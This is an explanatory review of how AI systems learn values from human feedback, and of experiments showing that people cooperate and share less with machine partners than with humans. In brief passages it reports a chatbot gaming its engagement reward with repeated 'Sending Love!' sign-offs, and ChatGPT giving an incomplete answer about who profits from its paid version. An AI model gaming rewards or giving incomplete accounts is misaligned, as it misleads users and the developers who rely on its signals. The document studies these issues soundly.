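# What human behavior toward machines implies for learning values from interaction data

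## How AI systems learn values from what people do

Developers of AI systems seldom write down what they want a system to value. A chatbot's answer can be accurate and still be rude, padded or irrelevant, and nobody has a formula that scores all of these qualities at once. Developers instead collect interaction data, which are records of what people do with an AI system (messages, ratings, edits, retries, choices), and use them to train the system to produce more of what people appear to prefer.

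When someone picks an AI system's answer, keeps it or praises it, developers take this as a sign that the person values it. Economists have long drawn the same inference from what shoppers buy. But unlike goods on a shelf, an AI system responds to the person and may be learning from them, and the person may not think it deserves much consideration. Evidence on whether the inference holds under these conditions comes mostly from experimental economics, psychology and machine learning.

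### Four kinds of data

The best-known kind of data comes from paid raters. A rater reads a request and two candidate answers, consults written guidelines and marks the better answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method of that name, describes scales with as many as eight steps, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, which developers often reduce to a choice between A and B. The preferred answer may still be a bad one, because the rater only compares it with the other. Raters also often have no use for the answer themselves, and they apply someone else's account of what "good" means.

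Companies also collect feedback from their own users. Chat assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer, or sometimes show two answers and ask which one the user prefers. This feedback is attractive because companies don't have to pay users or give them guidelines, but few users provide it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart, the "Love Reaction", on about 0.1% of its messages.

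Behavior that nobody intends as a rating is far more plentiful than deliberate ratings. The company Cursor makes a code editor that suggests code as programmers type. Its suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject. In a chat, the nearest equivalent is the user's next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' messages at later turns contained feedback on the previous answer. Users rarely gave praise, and mostly rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong (with or without a correction), or asked for something it had left out.

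Data also comes from tasks that a person and a machine share. A person might guide a robot arm through a motion so that the robot can copy it, push the arm off a bad path, or hit the off switch. Choices in a game where a machine is one of the players also fall into this category. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, separate information that people communicate on purpose from information that they leak. For example, a thumbs-up is meant as a message to someone, while deleting a line of code usually isn't. This distinction applies across all four kinds of data.

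### From choices to rewards

A reward model is a model, trained on human judgments or behavior, that scores how good an output or action is. The standard way to get scores out of comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is

P = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Taking the odds and then the natural logarithm gives an equivalent and simpler form:

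ln[P / (1 − P)] = r(A) − r(B)

If raters choose A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's reward exceeds B's by ln 3, about 1.10. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap doubles to about 2.20. At 50%, the gap is zero. Only the differences between rewards matter, since adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change any probability.

Developers rarely have a hundred raters for each pair of answers, so they fit one model to all the pairs together. They modify a language model to output a single number as an answer's score, then adjust it to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. For each pair, training minimizes −ln P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. This raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, with the strongest effect where the model had the order wrong. The fitted model can then score answers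 that no person has seen.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train a language model. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions, then collect people's preferences and fit the reward model to them. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Raters take no part in this last stage, so any mistake in the reward model about what people want also shapes what the language model learns.

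Reward models can also be trained without paired comparisons. Han and colleagues knew only whether each answer had received a heart, and trained their reward model to predict the probability that an answer would get one. Jeon and colleagues use one rule for demonstrations, corrections and the off switch. The person chooses from a set of options, and the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β represents how reliably the person picks the best one. Bradley–Terry is the case with two options. With an off switch, the options are to press it or leave it alone, so someone who presses it reveals that they would rather have the robot stop than carry on. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same scheme to distinguish ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations by the options each one offers. Jeon and colleagues point out that the options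 are often implicit, and that a designer who guesses them wrongly will infer the wrong reward.

### The assumption that choices reveal preferences

These formulas rest on revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that an observer can infer what people want from what they choose. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF to this theory and says that developers who use it take for granted that preferences adequately represent values, that rationality means maximizing preference satisfaction, and that training on preference data is a sound way to make AI safe.

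The formulas allow for only one kind of error. One way to derive the Bradley–Terry model is to assume that a rater perceives each answer's true reward plus a random error, and picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. These errors average out as data accumulate, but an error that always pushes in the same direction does not. Suppose that people's real preference for A over B would lead them to choose A 75% of the time, but something about the situation lowers the rate to 60%. The fitted reward gap is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41, instead of 1.10, and a million more comparisons under the same conditions would not correct it.

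Training without a reward model still requires assumptions about how users behave. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train language models directly on what users write next. The model computes the probability of each word in its original answer twice, once without the user's reply and once with it, and training favors the words that the reply made more probable. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised most of the models' scores on standard tests, so the replies do contain useful information. But the proof that the procedure maximizes the user's own reward relies on idealized assumptions about how users respond.

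Some critics doubt that people have stable preferences to reveal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often answer without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which people chose between two faces and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave confident reasons for choices they had never made. These serious objections concern whether preferences exist. Even people with firm preferences could behave toward a machine in ways that misstate them, and Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, note that researchers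 rarely test the assumption that actions reveal preferences faithfully.

### Games that measure how people treat a partner

Testing it requires a setting where the stakes are known and only the partner changes. Experimental economists have several short games, played for real money, that meet this requirement. They designed the games to measure social preferences, meaning the weight that a person's choices give to other people's payoffs and to fairness. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) is a guide to the main ones, and *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies* (Bartoš and Levely, 2023) explains what each is supposed to measure and what else can affect the results.

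In the dictator game, one player gets some money and can share all, part or none of it with another player, who has no say. Most people give something, even though they have nothing to gain. Economists read this as altruism, though a wish to follow a norm or a dislike of inequality may also contribute.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The lowest offer a responder will accept measures their aversion to getting less than the proposer, since a responder who rejects an unfair offer gives up money to punish it. The proposer's offer is harder to interpret, because a generous offer may come from kindness or from fear of rejection.

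In the trust game, an investor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it (typically by three), and the trustee decides how much to send back. Economists use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness. In a worldwide collection of studies that Bartoš and Levely cite, investors on average sent half of what they had and trustees returned about 37% of what they received, which made trust slightly profitable. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The second player's choice is unusually informative because the first player has already cooperated, so an expectation of being cheated can't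 explain taking the 100.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players chooses without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). The first number in each cell is your payoff, and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
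| You cooperate | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| You defect | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

You earn more by defecting whatever the other player does. You get 8 instead of 5 if they cooperate, and 3 instead of 1 if they defect. But if you both defect, you get 3 each, when you could have had 5 each by cooperating. The game measures willingness to cooperate, which depends on what players expect as well as what they care about, so someone who defects may be greedy or may only be wary. Karpus and colleagues therefore also asked players to predict what their partner would do.

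### Three reasons the data might mislead

People may care less about a machine partner than a human one. In their review *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) conclude that people share and cooperate less with machines than with one another. For example, someone might give another person 4 units out of 10 but give a machine only 1. A system that learned about generosity from the second choice would be right about how this person treats machines but would badly underestimate their generosity toward people. The error would go in the same direction for everyone who behaves this way, so more data of this kind would not remove it.

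People may also give strategic feedback, which they choose for its effect on the trained system rather than to report their preference. A user who finds answers slightly too long might mark every long one as terrible, hoping to move the system further than an honest rating would. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory for raters who misreport in this way. In experiments, people change their choices when they know that an algorithm will learn from them. The direction of the error is harder to guess here. Someone training a machine that will later deal with other people, for example, might act more fairly than they otherwise would.

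People may use feedback to communicate with a chatbot rather than to rate its answers. Han and colleagues found that users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly. Liu and colleagues found that some praise came from users who were trying to coax a chatbot into harmful tasks and praised it when it complied. One remedy is to learn from what people do instead of what they say. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) argues that actions "carry no courtesy", because a customer who gives up politely still doesn't buy. But the same paper acknowledges that behavior is a biased signal too.

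A log of clicks and messages may not show whether a user cares less about machines, is acting strategically, or is communicating. These can be distinguished only if the situation changes. Someone who cares less about machines would act differently toward a person, a strategic user would act differently if nothing were learning from them, and a user who is communicating would act differently if there were no one to talk to. Experiments can vary these conditions one at a time, whereas a deployed product usually holds them all fixed.

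Much of this learning now happens in deployed products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours. The company also judges the results partly by user behavior, such as whether the agent's edits stay in the code and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups. If such behavior doesn't accurately reflect what users want, a test that relies on it may miss the error.

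When Meta trained a chatbot to receive more hearts from users, the rate of hearts rose by up to 28% in a live test. When the optimization went too far, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model was accurate, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores and the actual changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues also found that new users who gave more hearts were somewhat more likely to still be active in their second week, which is some evidence that hearts go along with satisfaction. But returning to a product is also a behavior that needs interpreting, and even a model that predicts hearts almost perfectly doesn't show what users mean by them.

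## Games played with people and with machines

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which nearly 2,000 people from Amazon's online labor market played economic games with either a person or a machine. They wanted to distinguish between two reasons people might cooperate less with a machine. People might expect the machine to defect, which would make cooperating foolish, or they might expect it to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of it.

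Each participant played one game once and knew whether their partner was another participant or an AI agent. In the first experiments, the researchers described the AI as a system under development that would reason much as people do. They had it cooperate as often as people had in the same role. Each point was worth two cents, and the best possible result paid $2.

The experiments included Chicken and the stag hunt as well as the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the worst result comes when both players defect, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. In the stag hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate earns most by cooperating too (100 points, against 50 for defecting), but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

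| Game and role | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from people, and none of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. They cooperated less with the AI only where they could profit by letting a cooperative partner down. The biggest drop was among second players in the trust game, who knew their partner had cooperated when they chose whether to share the points or keep them all. Three-quarters shared with a person, but only a third with the AI. Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm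 exploitation, meaning that people expect machines to cooperate as much as humans do but take advantage of the machines more often.

The evidence is stronger for the trust game, where the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, than for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The gaps in those two games, 13 points each, passed the usual 5% threshold only because the researchers tested just for a drop. If they had tested for a difference in either direction, both p-values would have been just above 5%.

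The stag hunt tested another explanation, that people like to beat machines. In this game, a player who defects on a cooperator earns more than the partner but less than if both had cooperated. If people mainly wanted to win, they should have defected against the AI here too, but few did. They may still have had different motives for cooperating with the AI than with a person. Across the games, people who cooperated with the AI were more likely to give selfish reasons, while those who cooperated with a person were more likely to mention both players' interests.

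A cooperative first move in the trust game can be selfish, since the first player hopes to end up with 70 points instead of 30. To rule out this motive, the researchers designed a game in which one player does the other a favor with nothing to gain from it. The recipient then chooses between $1 each and $2 for themselves. When the favor came from a person, 43% of recipients shared, compared with 22% when it came from the AI. Each percentage is based on only about 50 people, but the difference is in the same direction as in the trust game.

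People who exploited the AI in this last game also reported much less guilt than people who exploited a person. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner in the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. Most people felt little guilt in either case, so Karpus and colleagues oversimplify slightly when they summarize the result as guilt toward humans but not toward AI.

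### When ChatGPT plays for someone else

In most of these experiments, nobody received the AI's winnings. Dvorak and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which ChatGPT made decisions for a real participant, who kept the money. Of the 3,552 people who took part, all in the United Kingdom, 2,905 played and 647 only tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. The players played five games with no feedback between them. Two-thirds of them made each decision twice, once for when the other person decided and once for when ChatGPT decided for that person.

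| Decision | The other person decides | ChatGPT decides for them |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sends money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Coordination game: picks the most popular option | 69% | 60% |

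All of these differences are statistically significant, but they don't all have the same cause. In the coordination game, two players each pick one of five planets and earn more if they pick the same one. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so selfishness can't explain the drop from 69% to 60%. Players presumably found it harder to guess what ChatGPT would pick. They also expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from a person, and Dvorak and colleagues consider a general lack of trust the most natural explanation for their results. Karpus and colleagues found no such difference in expectations, possibly because they had described their AI as similar to people, whereas Dvorak and colleagues' participants had their own ideas about ChatGPT.

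In this experiment, the amount people returned in the trust game best measures their concern for the partner, since the partner had already sent money. That amount fell by 0.2 units out of 6, or about 8%. The drop was far smaller than among Karpus and colleagues' second players, perhaps partly because a real person received the money.

Personalizing ChatGPT did not close the gap. In some groups, participants answered seven questions about their personality, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT used the answers when it decided for them. Their partners treated this version no better than the standard one. People who had used ChatGPT before also reacted no less negatively to it.

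The remaining third of the players did not know who was deciding. They knew that the other person could secretly hand the decision to ChatGPT and expected this to happen, as it did 41% of the time. Yet they behaved as if they were dealing with a human, scoring 0.71 on an index that combines all the decisions by their effect on the players' earnings. Players who knew whether ChatGPT was deciding scored 0.69 when a person decided and 0.65 when ChatGPT did. Similarly, in earlier repeated-game experiments that Karpus and colleagues cite, people cooperated with algorithms they took for human, but cooperation collapsed once they knew they were playing with algorithms.

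This suggests that people treat a machine worse only when they know it is a machine. But unlike the others, the players who knew also answered for a person and for ChatGPT one after the other, which may have led them to think their answers should differ. Karpus and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because each participant met only one kind of partner.

### What the studies show when pooled

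Researchers call the drop in cooperation or generosity toward a known machine the machine penalty, and they had signs of it long before ChatGPT. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), Chugunova and Sele's 2022 review of 138 papers found that people respond to machines with less emotion, think less about what a machine might have in mind, and cooperate with it less. But Tsvetkova and colleagues describe an older line of research in which people are polite to computers and return their favors.

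*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 146 studies to estimate how large the differences are on average. It put the results on a common scale using an effect size called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), with a correction for small samples. If people give a person 4 units on average, with a standard deviation of 2, a g of −0.65 would mean that they give a machine about 2.7. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

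| Outcome | g (machine compared with person) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behavior | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Strategic economic behavior | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Behavioral trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

Prosocial behavior covers voluntary acts that benefit the partner, such as sharing in a dictator game. Moral engagement includes moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt. Both are clearly lower with machines, and the studies agree fairly well. March's earlier review of games with computer players also found that people play more selfishly against them. But the two averages rest on only nine and eight studies. Zhou and colleagues searched only published work and tested for publication bias only where they had at least ten studies, so they did not test these two averages.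 If researchers who found no difference were less likely to publish, the true effects are smaller.

The other two rows seem to contradict the experiments above. Behavioral trust is the easier one to explain. It means taking a risk on a partner, as the first player in a trust game does, and someone can do that without caring about the partner. Karpus and colleagues also found no drop among first players, who cooperated with the AI 78% of the time and with a person 74% of the time. People can rely on a machine as much as on a person and still be more willing to exploit it. Results also vary between studies, so a near-zero average is compatible with a drop in some settings, such as Dvorak and colleagues' fall from 74% to 62%.

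The null result for strategic economic behavior has more to do with how Zhou and colleagues sorted the outcomes. They had planned to use an existing classification of responses, but it didn't fit the data, so they built their own categories from what the studies had measured. One of these, strategic economic behavior, covers deliberate choices in games where each player's result depends on the other's choice. By their definition, such choices can reflect a wish to earn more, a concern for fairness, trust or intuition. A category this broad can include games where selfish people would defect against a machine as well as games where they would gain nothing by doing so. In Karpus and colleagues' results, for example, the drop was 41 points for second players in the trust game and close to zero for first players, and an average across roles and games would have hidden it.

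Some of the drops are also small enough to be consistent with the pooled figure. Dvorak and colleagues' gap in the prisoner's dilemma is about −0.14 standard deviations, which is inside the confidence interval for strategic economic behavior. They could detect an effect of this size because nearly 2,000 people each made both decisions. The stag hunt illustrates the effect of sample size. Cooperation was 6 points lower with the machine in both experiments, but Karpus and colleagues, with about 100 people per group, reported no significant difference, while Dvorak and colleagues reported a clear one.

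Zhou and colleagues also did a Bayesian analysis, which found that the data on strategic economic behavior were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was some difference. But the "some difference" hypothesis gave a lot of weight to medium and large effects, so the result doesn't rule out a small one. For gains and losses in economic games, then, a small average penalty that is much larger in some situations fits the evidence better than no penalty.

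The meta-analysis also includes no studies of generative AI, because none met the criteria when Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024. They required the machine and the human partner to perform equally well at the task, which makes the comparison fair but excludes partners that behave in distinctively machine-like ways.

### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

Most of the experiments with economic games took place in Western countries. Karpus and colleagues later repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared their choices with those of the Americans in the 2021 experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, 41% of the Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 42% with the AI. In the trust game, 66% of second players shared with a person and 56% with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

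The results don't rule out a machine penalty in Japan. For the two games combined, the researchers calculate that a study like theirs would have only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of the size they observed. The evidence that the countries differ is stronger. In the trust game, the gap was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States, although the difference between the countries in the prisoner's dilemma could be due to chance.

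Japanese participants who exploited the AI also felt guiltier than Americans who did, rating their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 against 0.7. The Japanese participants felt about as bad about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a person. Guilt could explain their behavior, but the researchers measured it after the choice and can't say whether it was the cause. They suggest that people in Japan may be more inclined to believe that robots have feelings, or to think of a person who stands to gain from the AI's success. Whatever the explanation, a system that learned from one country's users would pick up habits that users elsewhere may not share.

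The penalty may also fade in groups. In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. They told some groups that the fourth player was a human and others that it was an AI. Contributions followed the same course under both labels, starting at 40 to 50 tokens and declining to 30 or 40, and people responded to what the rest of the group had given and to their own past choices. Any effect of the label was probably smaller than about 4 tokens. The researchers call this "normative equivalence", meaning that the same norms of cooperation seem to operate whether or not a group includes an AI.

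The experiment was not a very sensitive test of how people treat an AI, however. Participants saw only the group's total and couldn't tell what the fourth player had contributed. Whether the bot gave everything or nothing made no significant difference, so it isn't surprising that its label made no difference either. Contributing also helped people, because each token in the pot paid 0.375 tokens to every player, and two-thirds of what a participant gave to others therefore went to the other two humans. And 44 of the 236 participants said they had doubted the description of their group, though leaving them out did not change the result. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues that did find a penalty when participants believed all their partners were machines. They suggest that a human majority may protect cooperation.

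Anwar and Georgalos studied how people play repeated games when they can talk. In their experiment, 234 people at two British universities played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Without a chat, participants cooperated in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with a single chat before the game and 85% with a chat before every round. Chatting made a difference even in the first round, before participants had seen what GPT-5.2 would do in that game. In that round, 85% to 93% cooperated if they could chat every round, compared with 50% to 65% if they couldn't chat at all.

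Participants who chatted with another person cooperated about 8 points less than those who chatted with GPT-5.2. This difference was borderline statistically significant and faded in the last three games, so the safest conclusion is that people who could talk to the AI cooperated with it at least as much as with a person. Their strategies also seemed to differ. The most common strategy against a person was to copy the other player's last move, while against GPT-5.2 it was to always cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos warn that these strategies are hard to tell apart when hardly anyone defects.

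But high cooperation in a repeated game may have little to do with concern for the partner. Two cooperators earned 30 points each per round and two defectors 17, while someone who defected on a cooperator got 37. GPT-5.2 usually started by cooperating and then copied the participant's last move. Since a game lasted five rounds on average, someone who always cooperated could expect about 150 points, and someone who always defected about 105. A selfish player who understood this would cooperate. In Karpus and colleagues' one-round games, by contrast, a selfish second player did better by taking the money.

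The study also had no group that played against people without a chat, so there is no way to tell whether the 49% includes a machine penalty, which conversation then removed. The participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 came from one university, while those who played against people or without a chat came from another. Anwar and Georgalos expect this to have no effect because the two groups of students were similar, but both of their main comparisons depend on that assumption.

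*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 students in China played ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner and a short exchange of messages beforehand. Some played with people and others with versions of GPT-4 that had one of three personas. The cooperative agent tried to get the best joint result and always cooperated. The selfish agent tried only to raise its own score. The fair agent balanced its own interest with the common one, leaned slightly toward its own, and sometimes broke a promise. When students knew what their partner was, they cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with people, but significantly less with the other two, even though they had exchanged messages with those agents too.

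Always cooperating did not protect an agent from exploitation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agent did better because it behaved more like a person, cooperating but stopping when others took advantage. They repeated the experiment with students who knew only that a partner could be a machine or a human, and report that the main results stayed the same. This suggests that much of the low cooperation with the selfish and cooperative agents came from how the agents behaved rather than from the label "machine".

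Students treated even the fair agent differently from people, though they cooperated with both about as often. They agreed to cooperate more often with the agent but also broke these agreements more often, and the two differences roughly canceled out. They rated the agent as more trustworthy and likable than human partners but less able to feel. A system that learned only from the final choices would miss the difference in treatment because it would have no data on the agreements.

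### What small stakes can show about values

All of these experiments used small amounts of real money. A second player who exploited the AI in Karpus and colleagues' trust game gained an extra 60 cents. Someone who takes 60 cents from a machine might behave differently with a month's pay at stake, so the size of the drop in these games is a poor guide to its size elsewhere. Most second players gave up the extra money to be fair when the partner was a person. Because the sum was so small, need or strong temptation can't explain why most took it when the partner was an AI.

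Taking the money also need not be a moral failing. Karpus and colleagues point out that exploiting a machine that feels nothing may be rational. If nobody is worse off, a person can take all 100 points from an AI and still care a great deal about other people, so it would be a mistake to infer otherwise from the choice. A reward model fitted only to choices made with the AI would rank the selfish outcome above the shared one, while a model fitted to choices made with people would do the reverse.

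Most of the experiments also have one group play with people and a different group play with machines. They show that the average changes, but not whether the participants who are generous to people are also generous to machines. Some participants may treat both alike, while others switch from sharing everything to sharing nothing. A developer correcting for the machine penalty would need to know which participants respond in which way, because applying the average correction to everyone would misjudge both groups.

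The games also resemble some kinds of interaction data more than others. In the study with Japanese participants, Karpus and colleagues say they are concerned with machines that serve someone else, such as another person's self-driving car, not with tools people use for their own purposes. Drivers, negotiators and players in shared tasks face a conflict of interest like the one in these games. A person comparing two chatbot answers usually doesn't, and can honestly report which is better even if they are willing to exploit a machine. The games therefore give much more reason to doubt data in which people's choices divide something between themselves and a machine than to doubt ordinary judgments of quality.

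Where there is such a conflict, the behavior could reinforce itself. Karpus and colleagues based their AI's choices on how people had treated one another. They warn that machines may instead learn from how people treat machines, come to predict less cooperation, and cooperate less in return.

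## Why people give machines less

People may share less with machines because they think taking money from a machine harms nobody. If so, they should share more once they know that a person receives the machine's winnings. They may also expect machines to behave badly, feel no guilt about exploiting them, or see no risk of punishment. Several research teams have varied these conditions to see when the machine penalty shrinks.

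### Who gets the machine's money

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) begins by reviewing what participants in 160 earlier studies were told about a machine's winnings. In 132 studies, the researchers told them nothing. In 14, they said the machine earned the money, and in five they said nobody would get it. Only nine studies had a real person receive what the machine earned.

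They then ran an experiment with 1,198 Americans, 899 of whom made decisions. Each decision maker had one kind of partner and chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, one of which always gave the decision maker more. A third of the decision makers played the dictator game. For the rest, the partner first left the choice to them. This was a favor or an unkind move, depending on what the partner could have done instead. The decision makers were split into six groups, which had different partners or were told different things about who got the partner's money.

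| Partner | Who gets the partner's money | Less selfish option chosen | Weight on partner's payoff when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% | 0.35 |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Machine | Its programmer | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Machine | No information | 14.5% | About 0 |
| Machine | The machine keeps it | 13.4% | About 0 |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% | About 0 |

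The last column gives β, the weight that a person who has more than the partner puts on the partner's payoff. That person values an outcome at (1 − β) × their own payoff + β × the partner's payoff. With a β of 0.35, they would give up just over 50 pence to raise the partner's payoff by £1. With 0.24 or 0.25, they would give up just over 30 pence, and with zero they would give up nothing. It made no significant difference whether the beneficiary was another participant or the programmer. The programmer was in fact one of the experimenters, who put the money into the research budget.

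Decision makers who had less than their partner gave the partner's payoff almost no weight, whether the partner was a person or a machine. This suggests that people gave machines less because they were less willing to share an advantage with them, not because they envied machines more. A kind first move by a human partner raised the weight on that partner's payoff by 0.13, but a kind first move by a machine without a beneficiary had almost no effect.

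The 9.4% who chose the less selfish option when nobody got the money may have had reasons other than kindness to the machine. Some of these choices made the total payoff larger, which people may like for its own sake. When the total was no larger, only 3% to 5% of participants without a human beneficiary chose to give the machine more, and von Schenk and colleagues attribute this to confusion or a wish to look good to the experimenter.

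The mix of decision makers also differed depending on the partner, which the averages don't show. The researchers used a statistical model to sort decision makers into three types. With a human partner, 73% belonged to a type that dislikes having more than the other person and returns favors. When the partner was a machine whose earnings went to a person, 52% to 58% did. The share belonging to a type that strongly prefers to be ahead rose from 11% with a human partner to 55% when nobody got the machine's money. The researchers call this type "spiteful", which seems too strong when no other person is affected. The pattern suggests that many people stop sharing altogether while others change little, but no participant had both kinds of partner, so the study could not observe individuals changing.

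### What people believe when nobody tells them

Participants who knew nothing about what happened to the machine's winnings shared about as rarely as those who knew that the machine kept them. When the researchers asked after the game where the money went, 41.9% said nobody got it. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, and only 18.2% thought nobody got the money. Another 21.4% thought the experimenter kept it, compared with 3.8% of the players.

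Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people form these beliefs in a self-serving way. Someone who has just taken most of the money has a reason to believe that nobody lost out. The difference between the two groups is large and this explanation is plausible. But the players reported their beliefs only after choosing, so the experiment doesn't show whether they chose selfishly because of the belief or used it to excuse a choice they would have made anyway. They had also spent 30 rounds with the machine, which could have changed their beliefs for other reasons.

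Most earlier experiments didn't tell participants who profited, so some of the machine penalty in that literature may come from this convenient assumption. People outside the laboratory often don't know who profits either. When von Schenk and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether to buy its paid version, the answer was that payments did not benefit the chatbot personally, with no mention that OpenAI would receive them.

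### Bargaining when someone else may benefit

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested the effect of a human beneficiary in a game with more back-and-forth. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants bargained over 100 points for ten rounds. The first player made an offer, and the second could accept it or refuse and make a counteroffer. If the first player refused the counteroffer, they made a final offer. Each refusal cut the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

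A third of the participants bargained with one another, and the rest bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For half of those who faced the AI, its points were worth nothing to anyone. The other half were equally likely to be paid for their own points or for the points an AI had won against another participant.

| | With a person | With the AI | With the AI, human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by participants | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
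| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Participants accepting opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Agreements at the first stage | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |

Participants offered less to the AI than to a person, and their average offer did not rise significantly when the AI had a human beneficiary. But having a beneficiary made them much more willing to accept an unequal split from the AI. They refused only three such opening offers when there was a beneficiary, compared with 18 when there wasn't. They also reached agreement significantly earlier when the AI had a beneficiary, while bargaining with the AI alone did not differ significantly in speed from bargaining with a person.

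People may have refused less because a refusal now risked costing another participant money. Selfishness is a poor explanation, because refusing cost the participants themselves less now that their own points had only a 50% chance of counting. Still, each group had only 26 people, and the basic test of the difference in acceptance treats several answers from the same person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

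Fu and colleagues suggest that the advantage of moving first outweighed any concern for the beneficiary, so offers did not rise. A simpler possibility is that the beneficiary was not obvious enough. The researchers told participants only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, to avoid hinting at the behavior they hoped to see. Participants had to infer that the points they gave the AI could go to someone else. Most understood the payment rule, but many said it had little influence on their decisions.

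### Why exploitation can persist

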